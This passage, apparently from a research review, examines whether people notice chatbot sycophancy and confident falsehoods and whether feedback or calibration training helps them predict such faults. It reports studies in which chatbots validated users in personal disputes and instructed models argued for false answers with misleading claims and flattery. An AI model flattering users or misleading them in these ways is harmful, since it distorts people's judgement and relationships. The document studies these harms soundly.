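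In all three experiments the sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes than in the one with live conversations. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28 and 21 per cent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent lower in the live conversations. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, about half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

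These figures compare an AI that sides with the user to one that disapproves, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people more apologetic, so the harm compared with a balanced adviser could be smaller.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more inclined to use it again. These results alone don't prove that they missed the sycophancy, because people can enjoy having someone take their side even when they notice it. However, Stanford University's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, reports that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective at the same rate, and concludes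 that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

The evidence behind that claim is thin. The figures appear in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper. Participants wrote a few sentences about their impressions of the AI, and the researchers used GPT-4o to count how many described it as objective or unbiased: 7 per cent for the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent for the other. More than nine in ten people in each group didn't mention objectivity, and the researchers hadn't asked them to rate it for this comparison. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory. It shows that some people thought the sycophantic AI was neutral, since they praised it as "fair" or "free from bias", but it can't show how many of the others thought so too.

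*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives a more direct hint to the contrary. It compared an AI that affirmed users' views with one that stayed impartial, and used participants' perceptions as one check that the two behaved as designed. This suggests that people can notice the difference when asked about it, though in ordinary use nobody asks them.

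### Why agreement is hard to see

Much of the sycophancy in these studies didn't look like flattery. In one example from Stanford, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply's measured tone could pass for a counsellor's. A sycophantic reply can even contradict the user. Cheng and colleagues point out that if someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it has disagreed with them but still told them what they wanted to hear.

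A friendly tone also mattered little. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm, chatty style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A user who has learned to distrust gushing chatbots would therefore be relying on the wrong sign.

A better sign may be that the reply leaves out the other person's point of view. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot raised that point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did. But an omission is harder to spot than an insult, particularly for someone who is upset with the other person. When Ruth's chatbot told her that her sister had never understood her gift, it didn't mention any reason the sister might have had for worrying about the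 bakery, so Ruth would have had to think of one herself.

Knowing that the advice came from a machine didn't help either. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person, the first group trusted it less but were influenced just as much. Evidently, people can distrust AI in general without noticing what is wrong with a particular answer. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

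### Judging whether an answer is true

Unlike requests for advice about a family quarrel, factual questions have known answers, so they allow a cleaner test of whether people can tell a good reply from a bad one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran such a test in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the first of two main experiments, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

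People's estimates were only slightly better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own confidence, which the researchers computed from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it to readers.

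This supports looking inside a model more firmly than the MIT experiments do, because the correct answers show independently that the internal numbers are informative. There is no comparable evidence that a low empathy score is right when a user finds the chatbot kind.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People rated answers lower when the explanation began with "I am not sure". They could interpret the cues they were given, but the usual explanations contained poor cues, and length was misleading.

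Most participants also lacked the knowledge to catch errors themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose a different answer from the model's in 18 per cent of cases. They were right in 33 per cent of those cases, slightly less often than the model, which was right in 39 per cent.

The study also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers chose a mix of questions on which the models had high and low confidence, so the models were right only about half the time. Someone who expected a chatbot to be as reliable as it usually is would have looked overconfident. This choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The remaining mistakes are probably no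 easier for a layperson to find, though the study couldn't test this.

### Which faults people can see

Many users say they notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found people who had recognised it from stock praise, inconsistent answers, their own knowledge of the subject or other sources. The study can't show how common these people are. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, which mostly finds people who have already noticed it, because someone who mistakes flattery for honest praise has no reason to complain about it online.

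Interviews with the 24 students in *Invisible Saboteurs* help explain how both findings can be true. Twelve described everyday chatbots changing their answers to agree with them, but eight of those 12 had not identified sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used. They knew about the fault but missed it while they were absorbed in a difficult problem and being told they were on the right track. One of them remarked that wrong information is easy to identify if you know the field well.

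The easiest faults to notice are therefore probably those that show in the wording of a single reply, such as insults, unwanted romantic advances, a stiff and robotic manner or extravagant praise, because users can recognise them without expertise or a second opinion. This is partly an inference, since none of these studies tested whether people notice toxicity or romance. Users in distress may also notice coldness, because they feel the lack of warmth directly, but a person in crisis may be unable to judge whether a correct, detached reply is what they need.

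Quiet agreement with a bad plan is much harder to notice. It pleases the user and can sound balanced, and often the only sign of it is a missing objection. Confident falsehoods are also hard to spot for anyone who doesn't know the subject, and a long explanation makes them more convincing.

Gradual drift may be the hardest fault to notice, because each reply can seem reasonable beside the one before it. This too is an inference, since none of these experiments asked people to say when a chatbot's behaviour had changed. Ruth could scroll back and compare the ninth reply with the fourth, in which the chatbot had asked about her savings, but she would need a reason to look.

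People also seem to have trouble foreseeing effects they didn't ask for. They can predict fairly well whether an instruction will make a chatbot warmer, because warmth is what they asked for. They are worse at predicting the flattery that may come with it.

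## Do people get better with repeated sessions, and does it take feedback?

Someone who misses the flattery in their first chatbot might still learn enough to expect it in their tenth. No study appears to have tested this directly by giving lay users a series of chatbots and scoring how well they predicted harmful behaviour in each. In the 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues, people who chatted without any aid became more confident but no more accurate, which gives little reason for optimism.

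The best evidence on repetition comes from research on factual advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people stop relying on an assistant that keeps misleading them.

### Five conversations with an assistant

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and students got only about half of them right.

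Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Before each conversation, the researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right for some students, right half the time for others and never right for the rest. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and learned whether they were correct.

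The fifth conversation tested students on a question they felt unsure about, and the assistant always argued against their original answer. It persuaded over 95 per cent of students if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had never been right. Students had clearly learned something from its record. But the researchers estimated that students this unsure would have switched about 40 per cent of the time anyway, so the assistant was still persuasive after four straight errors. A good record also left students vulnerable to false claims, since the assistant that had always been right succeeded in 96 per cent of cases when it argued for a false answer.

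The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, who never found out whether their answers were correct. This time the assistant persuaded 90, 88 and 89 per cent of them, so its record made no difference.

Those two experiments took place at different times, and students had little reason to stick to their own answer on the last question. The third experiment addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not, and by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67 per cent gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

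Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. These messages persuaded fewer people, but feedback had a similar effect, with 25 per cent following a source that had always been right and 6 per cent following one that had always been wrong. Students may therefore have learned something simple, such as whether a particular source was usually right. Talking with the assistant made its advice more persuasive but did not clearly help students judge its reliability.

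The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online, gave all of them feedback, and paired each with either GPT-5 or another participant. Overall, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent. On the last question, a perfect record made people much more likely to agree with the AI but had little effect on whether they agreed with a human adviser.

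| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student unsure | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: student unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: student sure and correct | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: student sure and correct | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 as adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

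(The figures show how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the last question. Experiment 3 counts conversations only.)

The human advisers had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned them, often on a subject they knew little about. One supported a correct answer by writing that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". An adviser who turns out to be right after an explanation like that may look lucky, so these results don't establish that people are bad at judging other people's reliability.

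### What students noticed without feedback

In the second experiment, the best and worst assistants each discussed four answers that the student had been confident about, two right and two wrong. The truthful assistant disagreed with the two wrong answers, and the untruthful one disagreed with the two right ones. Both agreed twice and disagreed twice, so the student could tell which kind of assistant it was only from the quality of its arguments.

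Ordinary users often have more evidence to judge by. Someone who knows a subject well is usually right when they feel sure, so an adviser that keeps contradicting them is probably unreliable. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned to judge human advisers without feedback, partly because some of the advice was obviously implausible, such as a wildly wrong date for a famous event. The claim that people need feedback is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing when users don't know enough to check an answer, which is common because people often ask about things they don't know.

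When the assistant disagreed with students during the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded 83 per cent of them if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. Afterwards, students correctly estimated that the truthful assistant had made fewer errors. Yet on the last question they followed both assistants equally. They had resisted particular false claims without becoming more sceptical of the assistant that made them. Ruth could easily do the same, dismissing one compliment as overdone and believing the next.

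Knowing more about the subject did not seem to help. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Why trust could only fall

GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin warily and trust the assistant more as it proved itself, but after four correct answers the figure was 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. Trust that starts this high has much more room to fall than to rise, but people can't lose trust over errors they never discover, so without feedback it tends to stay high.

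A good record probably increases trust a little. The assistant was telling the truth in most of those first conversations, and true answers are easier to defend. When the researchers used as a baseline first conversations in which true and false answers were equally likely, a perfect record raised the assistant's success from 74 to 90 per cent. They had not planned that comparison, and a second version of it gave a weaker result.

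The experiments did not test why people trusted the assistant so much from the start. Jones and colleagues point out that they presented it as a neutral adviser, that participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and that the model's arguments were fluent and detailed. Many participants had presumably used chatbots that answered such questions well. If so, their initial trust was reasonable, and the experiments gave them an unusually bad assistant.

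Expectations can also come from advertising. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told 162 people that they would be using the model they actually got, a better one or a worse one. The description did not affect the quality of people's work, but it did affect how they rated the models, and after three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. Changes in ratings were related to whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt using it, not to how well they had done. This is partly unsurprising, because expectations and impressions were both self-reported and participants never saw their scores. But it fits the results on advice, in that people revised their opinions mostly according to their own sense of how things had gone.

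### Mistake or deception?

After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. Students whose assistant was never right knew that it was often wrong and rated it as unreliable. But on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated honest error (5.7) almost as likely as deliberate instruction (5.9), which was the true explanation.

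Feedback couldn't show students whether the assistant was ignorant or lying, because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Four wrong answers in a row were some evidence of lying, since an assistant guessing between two answers has only a one in sixteen chance of getting all four wrong. However, the researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong, so an honest assistant with common misconceptions might also have failed all four. To tell the difference, students would have needed many more conversations, or questions that any honest assistant could answer correctly.

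The later results are mixed. Students in the second experiment, who had no feedback, did not rate the untruthful assistant as significantly more deceptive, but those in the third experiment who talked with it without feedback did. People may sometimes sense that an assistant is working against them, but this evidence doesn't show that they do so reliably.

The difference matters because a chatbot that is merely mistaken will mostly fail on difficult subjects, while one that tends to please its user will fail wherever the truth is unwelcome, even on easy subjects. If Ruth decides that her chatbot knows too little about bakeries, she has no reason to expect the same flattery when she asks about her marriage.

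### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must be regular enough that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often have both, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead usually don't, though they may feel just as sure.

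Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, add that people learn something in one setting and apply it in another. They call the environment kind when the two settings match closely, and wicked when they don't. Practice in a wicked environment can make a person worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and every case he caused seemed to confirm his skill.

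This account fits the results on advice well. In the first experiment, students with the always-right or never-right assistant saw perfectly regular behaviour and got immediate feedback, so four conversations were enough to change how much they relied on it. In the second experiment, the assistant's behaviour was just as regular, but students didn't learn to use the pattern without feedback.

### Chat as a learning environment

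Chat has some of the regularity that people need in order to learn. Lu and colleagues found that a model's replies depend heavily on the user's latest message, so a user could in principle learn that emotional disclosures are riskier than requests for a checklist.

Feedback is the larger problem. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory it may come late, concern an outcome with several possible causes, or never come, as with many questions about relationships. If Ruth opens her bakery and it closes two years later, she may blame the rent. If it succeeds, the chatbot's praise will look like good judgement, even if it would have praised any plan. If her relationship with her sister cools, she can't know how it would have gone after more balanced advice.

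Flattery is worse than no feedback because it feels like success. Ruth leaves each conversation pleased, and people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies higher than critical ones. Ten such sessions could convince her that the chatbot is unusually perceptive. Like the typhoid doctor, she also helps create the evidence for her belief, because she describes the plan in hopeful words and the chatbot responds to that description.

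The transcripts from the advice experiments offer a little supporting evidence. When the assistant's opening message flattered someone who disagreed with it, the odds that the person would come to agree were about two and a half times as high as without flattery, even after the researchers adjusted for how the person had started the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

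Companies also replace their models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, so the researchers switched to GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40 per cent of conversations, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 per cent of conversations, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4.5. A user who had learned to treat flattery as the warning sign would have been looking for the wrong thing after the change.

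Users should find it easier to learn about faults they can see for themselves, such as insults, because they get feedback each time one occurs, which they don't get from flattery or quiet agreement. Someone who asks for "edgy" characters and gets abuse from three of them will probably expect it from the fourth.

All of this is inference, because Jones and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict toxic, cold or sycophantic behaviour. They measured whether people adopted an assistant's answers to factual questions, in five short conversations on a single day. Their assistants also followed fixed instructions about which side to take. Drift may be harder to learn about, because a chatbot that has behaved well for eight turns may behave badly in the ninth.

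### From one answer to the next

Even with perfect feedback, users learn only about replies they have already seen, so they have to generalise to predict the next one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an influential early study of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to simple logic puzzles.

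For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they would learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it correctly answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. It did so fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, which means that people generalise in consistent ways. The small model predicted that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones, and that failure on an easy question lowers expectations for hard ones.

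Language models sometimes fail questions that people expect them to get right. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out who was playing where in a football match after several players had swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. Vafa and colleagues took eight models, all now old, and calculated what would happen if people used each one only for questions they expected it to get right. GPT-4 did best if people were willing to use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst if they required near certainty because mistakes mattered more. This was because its good answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. The differences in the second case were very small, though (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model), and they rest on estimates of people's beliefs rather than on decisions people made.

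Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these errors because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. The study used school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do better on the easy problems, and they lost more faith in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

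They then tested whether feedback would correct this. Participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI to solve a problem, and after each choice learned whether their pick had succeeded. The best policy was to use the AI for problems that people find hard and humans for the rest. One group worked with a human-like AI, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, and another worked with the same AI presented as a plain "black box". At the end, 34 per cent of the first group still wanted to use the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent of the second. The best policy was chosen by 55 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and participants saw results only for the option they picked. Even so, many people still misjudged when to use the AI after 60 rounds of immediate feedback, and a human-like presentation made this more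 likely. This is worrying for companion chatbots, which are designed to seem human.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to make a long series of predictions about the same AI assistant, which neither of the studies above did. Participants worked through 30 problems with the assistant, which was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. After each problem, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

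The researchers compared each change in these estimates with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, would require:

change = (*f* - *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the rule's estimate before the problem, *t* is the number of results seen so far, including this one, and *n* is the weight of the person's initial opinion. Suppose Ruth first thinks that an assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen nine results. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate should change by (0 - 0.7) / (9 + 1) = -0.07, to 63 per cent.

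People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. Where they could, the researchers worked out *n* from what participants had said they would believe after one right or wrong answer, so people reacted less to real results than their own earlier answers implied they should.

They also carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers treat this as an error because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. But participants didn't know that, and it is reasonable to think an assistant that is good at one thing may be good at another. The mistake is relying too heavily on that assumption, which people may be slow to stop doing. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*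 (2023) had already reported that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they are not.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the average hid the 67 per cent of estimates that had not changed at all after feedback. When people did change their estimates, they moved them almost as far as Bayes' rule required, and they were more likely to make a change when the result had surprised them. But an estimate may stay the same because of rounding, boredom or a shift in opinion too small to report, and looking only at the estimates that moved makes people seem more responsive than they are. These results therefore do not establish that people ignore most feedback and learn properly from the rest.

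Users who see a chatbot behave well in one kind of conversation may expect it to behave well in all the others, and so fail to foresee its faults. Ruth's chatbot gave her a sensible plan for the week and asked a good question about her savings. If she generalises as the participants did, she will expect equally sensible replies when she complains about her sister.

### Weeks and months

Hour-long experiments can't show what people learn over months of use. No months-long study appears to have scored users' predictions of a chatbot's behaviour. The existing longer studies tracked people's opinions or habits.

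Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots knew personal details about the user. People came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, mainly because they had spent more time with it and not because it knew more about them. Their opinions may have become more accurate if the advice was good, but growing attachment could produce the same rise. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked how users of a companion chatbot perceived it over four weeks.

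The largest study of habits, Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), covers about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Frequent users wrote more complex messages and completed more of their tasks than infrequent users, but they had differed from early on, so practice may not explain the gap. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 2 per cent at most. The results show no sign that months of ordinary use turn beginners into experts, but this is only indirect evidence, because people's expectations could improve without changing how they write.

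Users' accounts suggest that chatbot errors affect them very differently. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' confident falsehoods. Nearly half said that such errors had not changed their trust, a fifth said their trust had fallen slightly, and almost a third said it had fallen a lot. Some of those in the last group had not known that chatbots make things up until the survey showed them an example. One of them, who had been using ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust".

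## What could calibration training add?

In calibration training, people make many predictions, state how confident they are in each one, and then see how well their confidence matched the outcomes. Ruth might read 20 system prompts, estimate for each the chance that the chatbot will flatter its user within ten turns, and then compare her estimates with what it did. The experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that learning whether each answer was right can change how much people rely on an assistant. Calibration training also scores how confident people were in each answer.

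No published study appears to have used calibration training to teach lay users to predict a chatbot's harmful behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from studies of quizzes, political forecasting, AI-written text and lessons about AI, so applying it to chatbot flattery or coldness is an inference.

### How to score a forecast

A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic in four of Ruth's next ten sessions. If she puts the chance of sycophancy at 10 per cent each time, each sycophantic session adds (0.1 - 1)² = 0.81 and each other session adds (0.1 - 0)² = 0.01. Her score is (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33.

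Her neighbour says 40 per cent every time and scores 0.24. A friend says 80 per cent for the four sycophantic sessions and 10 per cent for the other six, and scores 0.022.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, explain that the score combines three quantities:

Brier score = miscalibration - discrimination + variability

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each probability a person stated and the rate at which the event happened when they stated that probability. Discrimination measures how far those rates lie from the overall rate, so it is high when someone gives different answers for good and bad sessions. Variability depends only on how common the event is, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for everyone.

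| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: always 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Neighbour: always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Friend: 80% or 10% | 0.022 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

The friend is slightly less well calibrated than the neighbour, because sycophancy occurred every time the friend said 80 per cent. But only the friend could tell Ruth which sessions to be careful in. Training that raised Ruth's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent would improve her score by more than a quarter, but it would not help her identify those sessions.

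### Confidence is easier to correct than knowledge

People can learn to adjust their confidence quickly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. According to Stone and Opel, the training had no effect on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because telling people they are too sure gives them a reason to lower their stated confidence but doesn't tell them which answers are wrong.

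Stone and Opel tested this difference with 84 students who knew little about art history. They looked at 100 artworks and stated the chance that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a personal graph comparing their confidence with their results, along with a few minutes of advice. Another group attended a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the periods, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new works.

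On the harder works, the graph reduced students' overconfidence from 19 to 11 percentage points but did not improve their discrimination. The lecture raised the share of correct answers from 57 to 71 per cent and improved discrimination, but left students as overconfident as before. On the easier works, students were also right more often after the lecture, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so overconfidence increased from 4 to 11 points.

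This suggests that chatbot users need both kinds of teaching. A lesson on what makes a chatbot flatter users could help Ruth tell a risky conversation from a safe one, but she may overestimate her new skill if she never checks her predictions.

Calibration can also improve simply because people become less confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts were too sure of their estimates of quantities, such as a city's population, and not sure enough of their answers to true-or-false questions. Afterwards, their estimates of quantities were better calibrated, but they were even less sure of their true-or-false answers. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less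 confident overall and did not improve their ability to judge when they were right. The study had no comparison group, but Stone and Opel's results show a possible sign of the same effect. Their students who received graphs went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident on the easier works.

### Training people to forecast real events

Forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015 gave more encouraging results. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or a course of less than an hour. The volunteers then spent about nine months forecasting events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones, depending on the year, and were still ahead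 at the end of each tournament. In the second year, for example, the trained group scored 0.34 and the untrained group 0.39. These scores use an older scale from 0 to 2, so they should be halved for comparison with Ruth's.

Chang and colleagues also report that the training improved both calibration and discrimination. Besides caution, the course taught forecasters how to update a forecast and how to start from the record of similar past events. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when forecasters said they had used such a record, but they may have used it mostly on questions where good records existed.

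Experience alone helped much less. In the second year, untrained people with a year's experience scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored slightly worse. People who forecast the same question more often tended to be more accurate, but they may also have been more motivated.

These volunteers were not typical chatbot users. In the later years, about two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and the analysis left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. The method would also be harder to apply to chatbots, because Ruth would have nowhere to look up how often companions with prompts like hers become sycophantic. If companies or independent testers published such rates for common kinds of chatbot, lay users would have a much better starting point.

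### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Recognising AI-written text is closer to judging a chatbot, because people have to find signs of a hidden property in a model's writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants picked the passage they thought a person had written and said how sure they were. Those told the answer after each pair were right 65 per cent of the time over 17 pairs, compared with 55 per cent for those who were not. Only the group told the answers improved as it went along.

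The groups with and without feedback were about equally confident on average, but feedback changed when people felt confident. Without it, people who chose the highest confidence rating were wrong more often than right. Many had false ideas about how AI writes, such as how stiff or readable its prose would be, and got no correction. With feedback, people who felt very sure were usually right. This is better than the analysts' general loss of confidence, but the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

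The improvement may not extend far beyond this task. Participants compared two passages side by side, in one session, with text from one model. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised people's accuracy on text from GPT-3, an older model, to only about 55 per cent. Ruth's task is also harder, because she has to predict replies the chatbot hasn't written yet.

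### Teaching people where an AI goes wrong

Researchers have also tried showing people an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it, which is called onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had crowd workers answer questions with an AI's help and write their own rules for when to rely on it. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. In a 2023 follow-up, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find the kinds of case in which people relied on an AI wrongly, then taught people plain-language rules for those cases.

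In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's confidence in their own judgement. People who overrate their judgement may ignore good advice, and those who underrate it may accept bad advice. Correcting this self-confidence improved the decisions participants made with an AI and made their reliance on it more rational in some respects.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from telling lay users about a model's limitations. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each participant first received one of five introductions. The least informative contained no example predictions, while the most cautionary showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Participants then rated how much they trusted each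 of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was.

The cautionary introduction, compared with the least informative one, changed how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but only on some measures. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The introductions explained about 3 per cent of the variation in how well the ratings matched performance, while the particular set of 15 cases explained about 30 per cent. Whether people saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

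Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about training, because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. The researchers' attempt to model calibration over time also failed, so they could report only how trust had changed. The study is better evidence that describing an AI's weaknesses is a poor substitute for practice in which people learn the correct answers.

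### Warnings and lessons about AI

The simplest form of teaching is a warning label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The chatbot was instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the eight-turn conversation. One said only that the chatbot was an AI. This banner had no detectable effect. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

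The two banners about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective, but people felt just as understood and cared for as without a label. The banners did not significantly change how willing people were to make amends or how right they thought they were, though the results don't rule out a small effect on the latter. Every chatbot in the experiment was sycophantic, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps people tell a flattering chatbot from a fair one.

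A workshop with practice produced more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour session, some pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups. They read a prompt, predicted whether it would get a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the reply. Of these studies, this one came closest to teaching people to anticipate a chatbot's replies.

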